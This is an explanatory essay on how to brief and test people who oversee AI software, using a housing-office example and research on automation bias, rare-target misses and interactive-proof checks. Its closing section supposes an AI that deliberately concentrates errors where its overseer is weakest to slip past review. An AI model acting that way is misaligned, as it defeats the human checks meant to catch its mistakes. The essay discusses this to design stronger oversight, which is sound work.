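Rejecting good advice does more harm the more accurate the AI is. Suppose an overseer disagrees with the AI in 100 cases and behaves like the people in the table. If the AI is right in 50 of those cases, she will handle 55 of the 100 correctly with plain advice and 57 with highlighting. If it is right in 90, she will handle 64 correctly with plain advice but only 53 with highlighting.

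People could not use their confidence to detect these mistakes. On the logic problems, their confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI than after they made the right one.

### More AI literacy, less accurate self-assessment

All these lessons and warnings were brief, and people who have learned about AI over several years might do better. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 law-school logic problems and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. People without AI averaged 9.5 in the earlier online study by Jansen and colleagues. The gain and the overestimate were both about 3.5 points, which the researchers round to three and four.

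A second study, by Fernandes and colleagues, suggests that the AI didn't cause the overestimate. The researchers offered 452 people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately, and had some of them work without AI. People overestimated their scores by 3.8 points with AI and by 3.9 points without it, because the AI raised their scores and their estimates by about the same amount.

In the first study, participants also rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was 0.21, so claimed understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and using it in practice, had no clear link with overestimation.

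This correlation does not show that learning about AI makes people overrate themselves. Both measures depend on what people said about themselves, and someone who overrates her technical knowledge may also overrate her test score. The study included no teaching, so we can't tell what effect a course would have had.

The lack of a benefit is more relevant to an employer who hopes that a technical introduction will meet the duty to support AI literacy. People who claimed more technical understanding did not score higher, and they were no better at being more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Most participants were only slightly better than chance. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer from the same person, there was a 62% chance that the person was more confident in the right one, compared with 50% for guessing. About 59% of participants described relying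 heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

### General lessons and practice on one system

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people deal with AI errors, separates three things a lesson might change: whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. A lesson can change the first without changing the others. In one experiment it describes, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not make particular false claims less influential. In another, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

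Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera and colleagues described an AI's typical failures to users in three kinds of task, the users became better at catching errors and at deciding when to rely on the AI. Chiang and Yin got a similar result, according to He and colleagues, from a brief session on how a model's performance can differ across kinds of data. People then relied less on the model when it faced data unlike its training data.

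A housing officer who knows that her software skips second pages can check applications with two-page letters first. If she knows only that "AI can make mistakes", she has no reason to check one application before another.

People can also learn a system's habits by working with it. In a 2026 experiment, participants learned over 50 trials to read an AI's confidence signals. Suppose the housing software marks 60 of 100 proposals as "high confidence" and gets 57 of them right. It marks the other 40 as "medium" and gets 28 right. An officer who knows only that the software is wrong 15% of the time has to choose at random which 40 proposals to send to an expert, and will catch about 6 of the 15 errors. An officer who has learned what the labels mean will send the 40 marked "medium" and catch 12.

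This kind of practice has limits. The officer would still miss the three errors marked "high confidence", and a software update could change what the labels mean. She also needs to find out which proposals were wrong. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants got feedback only in a practice round before the AI appeared. In the first experiment, participants who knew nothing about the AI's error rate copied its mistakes more often in the second half of their time with it than in the first half.

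### How much to trust, or when

Teaching might change how much an overseer trusts an AI overall, or help her judge when to trust it. General lessons and warnings seem mainly to change overall trust, and even that effect is unreliable, since the same warning worked in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments but not clearly in the next. Practice with feedback and lessons about a particular system's failures are the most promising ways to improve her judgment, although researchers have tested these much less.

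An employer who only wants staff to trust an AI less can require a second check on every output, or on one in five, without teaching them anything. But an officer reviewing a hundred applications wouldn't know from such a rule which ones the software had misread. Identifying those requires knowing where the software fails, so someone must test it on cases with known answers before the briefing begins.

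## How should a briefed overseer be tested?

If an employer has collected cases with known answers to find out where its software fails, it can test the overseer on other cases from the same source. After two days of briefing, the housing officer might review 250 past applications, each with the software's proposal, and decide whether to accept the proposal, reject it or refer it to an expert. Specialists have already checked the applications, so the employer knows that 50 of the proposals are wrong.

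### Building the test

The test should use applications from the office's own files that the officer did not see during the briefing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, so researchers have little idea of how oversight works in practice. Testing officers on logic puzzles would likewise leave an employer with little idea of how they oversee real applications.

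If the software rarely makes mistakes, the employer has to plant some, for example by altering proposals in the ways the software has gone wrong before. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did something similar with short AI-written summaries of company accounts. Its reviewers were AI models, but one result is a useful warning for human tests. The reviewer caught 32% of the faulty summaries when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lines, and all of them with nine. Similarly, an officer who gets twenty minutes per application in the test but five at work will probably do better in the test.

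The overseer should give a verdict and a confidence rating for every application, including those she refers. Otherwise the employer can't tell whether she referred the cases she would have got wrong. The employer also needs to compare her confidence ratings with her accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code, and they were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

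She should take the test again some weeks later, with new applications, since people can lose much of what they learned. For comparison, a group of colleagues chosen at random to be briefed later should also take both tests.

### Is she better than a rubber stamp?

Suppose the officer refers nothing, catches 35 of the 50 wrong proposals, and wrongly rejects 35 of the 200 right ones. She judges 200 of the 250 proposals correctly, or 80%. Someone who accepted every proposal without reading it would also score 80%.

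The comparison could be much worse for her at work. The table assumes that the software makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 real applications, and that she catches the same share of its mistakes and wrongly rejects the same share of its correct decisions as in the test.

| | Test: 250 applications | Work: 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong proposals she catches | 35 | 28 |
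| Right proposals she rejects | 35 | 168 |
| Her correct verdicts | 80% | 82% |
| Correct verdicts if she always accepts | 80% | 96% |

Her accuracy has gone up, but she is now 14 points less accurate than approving every proposal would be. She may still be worth employing, because accepting a wrong proposal can be much worse than rejecting a right one. She rejects six right proposals for every wrong one she catches, so she does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong one is more than six times as bad. The employer should decide how much worse it is before seeing anyone's results.

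Other simple rules are harder to beat. If the software labels some proposals "medium confidence", the office could send all of those to an expert without asking the officer. She should catch more errors than this rule does with the same number of referrals. Her confidence ratings should also earn a better Brier score than she would get by giving her overall accuracy as her confidence every time.

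### How many cases are enough?

Luck affects any test score. If someone's true success rate is *p* and she judges *n* cases, her score will fall within this margin of *p* about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose the officer's true success rate is 80% on the verdicts she gives with 80% confidence. The margin of error in measuring that rate is about 18 points with 20 such verdicts, 8 with 100, and 4 with 400. Each confidence level she uses needs enough verdicts of its own, so even 250 applications may be too few to draw her calibration curve accurately.

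The officer's catch rate depends only on the planted errors. She caught 35 of 50, or 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so her true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 83%. An employer who requires 80% can't tell whether she meets the standard. The margin of error on the difference between two such officers' rates is about 18 points, so the employer should judge the briefing by comparing group averages rather than a few individuals.

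An overseer who catches all 60 errors in a test might still miss nearly 5% of errors in general, because someone who misses one in 20 has about a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). To show with the same confidence that she misses fewer than one in 100, she would have to catch about 300 in a row.

Reviewing 250 applications at five minutes each takes about 21 hours, so an employer could spread the reviews over several weeks or test the overseer during her ordinary work.

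### People miss what they rarely see

A test in which one proposal in five is wrong may also overstate how well the officer would do at work, by keeping her alert. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

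Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in the session, where half the cases had cancer.

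The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An officer who often sees wrong income figures might stay alert to those but overlook an error that turns up once a year.

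*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people generally remain as able to tell a target from a distraction, but need more evidence before they report one. Suppose the officer can tell right proposals from wrong ones with a sensitivity (d') of 2. In a test where half the proposals are wrong, she might miss 16% of the errors and wrongly reject 16% of the right proposals. At work, where wrong proposals are rarer, she might be just as able to tell them apart but readier to accept, and so miss 40% of the errors and wrongly reject only 4% of the right proposals.

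Feedback after every case made this shift larger, probably because most of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. But people also need prompt feedback to learn what errors look like. One compromise would be to give feedback during the briefing, when errors are frequent, and withhold it while testing the overseer on a realistic mix of cases. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals published striking results more readily.

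Nearly all this research is about searching images, which differs from an officer's task of comparing a letter with a summary. Labeling data to train AI systems is closer to that task. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that labelers also missed targets more often when they were rare. Combining several people's labels usually reduced the misses, but not in a condition where individuals missed more than half. If three people each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%. If a single objection is enough to send a case to an expert, the three together miss 22%, but they also send the expert more correct proposals.

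### False guns in real luggage

Airports test screeners while keeping targets fairly rare. A computer inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images throughout a screener's shift, typically for 1–4% of bags. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the system as the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing it. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the false image to check for a real weapon.

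In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. A reliability of 0.9 took 481.

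Those numbers would be hard to reach in a housing office. The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months. An officer who checks 200 applications a week, with errors planted in 3% of them, would see six a week. Reaching 214 would take about eight months, and the software may have changed by then.

The scores do reflect how well screeners find real objects. The airport also sent people through with hidden weapons in nearly 1,200 covert tests, and screeners found 79% of the weapons. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners did better on planted images than in the covert tests, perhaps because some of the images look artificial. Average scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the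 images.

Planting targets may improve detection as well as measure it. In the experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, the researchers added 50 extra displays with a target to 150 ordinary ones, and 80% of the extra targets were the same letter. Students' catch rate for that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers never planted one of the letters, students got no better at finding it. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they saw most often.

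An employer who plants only missing second pages may therefore train the officer to look only for those. The employer should plant every kind of error it knows about and keep adding new ones. Letters are simple, though, and Becker and colleagues think varied weapons might still make people alert to weapons in general. They also cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted planted images, compared with airports that hadn't, but airports' performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check.

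Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to get people to miss fewer rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among mammograms improved detection no more than having two people read each mammogram.

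A housing office that tested its officers the way airports do would also need the system to restore the correct proposal as soon as the officer gives her verdict, so that no family loses a flat because of a test.

### When nobody can mark the answers

The tests described so far depend on someone knowing which proposals are wrong. If an AI knows more than any available expert, no specialist can identify the wrong ones beforehand. The employer could instead test the overseer on questions that experts can answer and she can't, as researchers on scalable oversight do. But this test is only useful if the AI's mistakes on harder questions resemble its mistakes on these.

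Testers can mark some of an overseer's verdicts by waiting to see what happens. A hospital could ask her to accept or reject an AI's predictions of which patients will develop a tumour within two years, store her verdicts, and mark them when the two years are up. Her verdicts must not affect treatment, because treatment could change the outcomes. The hospital will have to wait two years to find out whether she was qualified, and may have replaced the AI by then.

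In mathematics, people can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, works even when the proof was written by a more capable AI. The overseer then only has to judge whether the formal statement means what people think it means, and an employer can test that by giving her statements with deliberate mistranslations. This approach doesn't apply to most decisions about housing or medicine, because they don't come with a formal proof.

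Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what an overseer could safely conclude by questioning an AI. They borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, for example, that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. She then picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails, and otherwise keeps checking until she has enough evidence to accept it.

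If there are *J* requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a random pick finds it with a probability of at least 1/*J*, whatever the AI says. But the organiser may slip. If she carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least *c*, then

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − *c*/*J*

With 10 requirements and a *c* of 0.9, a bad schedule has a 0.91 chance of passing each check. The overseer needs 32 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, because 0.91³² is just under 0.05. With 100 requirements, she needs more than 300.

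A good schedule also has to pass all 32 checks. Suppose the AI always supplies the right records, but any mistake by the organiser makes her reject the schedule. If she carried out each check correctly 90% of the time, she would accept a good schedule only about 3% of the time. To accept good schedules at least 90% of the time, she would need to carry out each check correctly about 99.7% of the time.

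Stronger checks make the task far easier. Suppose an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers (matrices). A shortcut using random numbers exposes a wrong answer at least half the time without repeating the whole multiplication. If the overseer made no mistakes, five such checks would miss a wrong answer at most once in 32 times. Using assumed figures for human error, Zhang and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 3.3% on the chance of error with five checks, compared with 6.2% for a person who does the full multiplication once.

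This partly answers the objection, because the employer now needs to know how often a check exposes a false claim and how reliably the overseer carries out the check, rather than whether the AI is right. It can sometimes work out the first from the task, and it can test the second on easy cases with known answers. But Zhang and colleagues had no human participants, and say nobody has yet measured whether people can do these checks reliably. Many tasks, such as judging whether a medical letter supports a family's claim, also don't break down into a complete list of requirements.

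### An AI that tries to mislead

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions and a smaller AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged the answers and decided whether to accept them. On GPQA, the smaller model accepted 67% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones unchanged. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test covering many subjects, it accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. Anyone who had approved it as an overseer based on its GPQA results would have badly misjudged how it would do on the harder test, even though the answering model wasn't trying to deceive it.

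An AI that did try could do more damage, because it would choose where to put its errors. Suppose 30 of the officer's 50 planted errors concerned income figures and 20 concerned medical letters, and she caught 29 of the first kind and 6 of the second, again 70% overall. That 70% is a fair estimate if the software makes both kinds of mistake in the same proportions at work, but if it learns that she misses more errors about medical letters and makes only that kind, she will catch about 30%.

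For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate, across people or tasks, can't be used as *c* in their formula, because *c* has to hold whatever the AI does. An AI could present accurate records in a way that makes them harder to compare. An employer worried about deception should look at the category of error the overseer does worst on, and pay someone who has seen her earlier results to try to slip mistakes past her. The employer will still learn only how well she does against that person's tricks.

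Random checks offer more protection because the AI can't predict them. Suppose the officer picks one application in five at random and works through the original file without looking at the software's summary. If she spots 90% of the errors in the files she opens, she has an 18% chance of catching any given error, wherever the software put it. If there are ten errors, she will probably miss about eight, but she has an 86% chance of finding at least one and can then warn her employer about the software.
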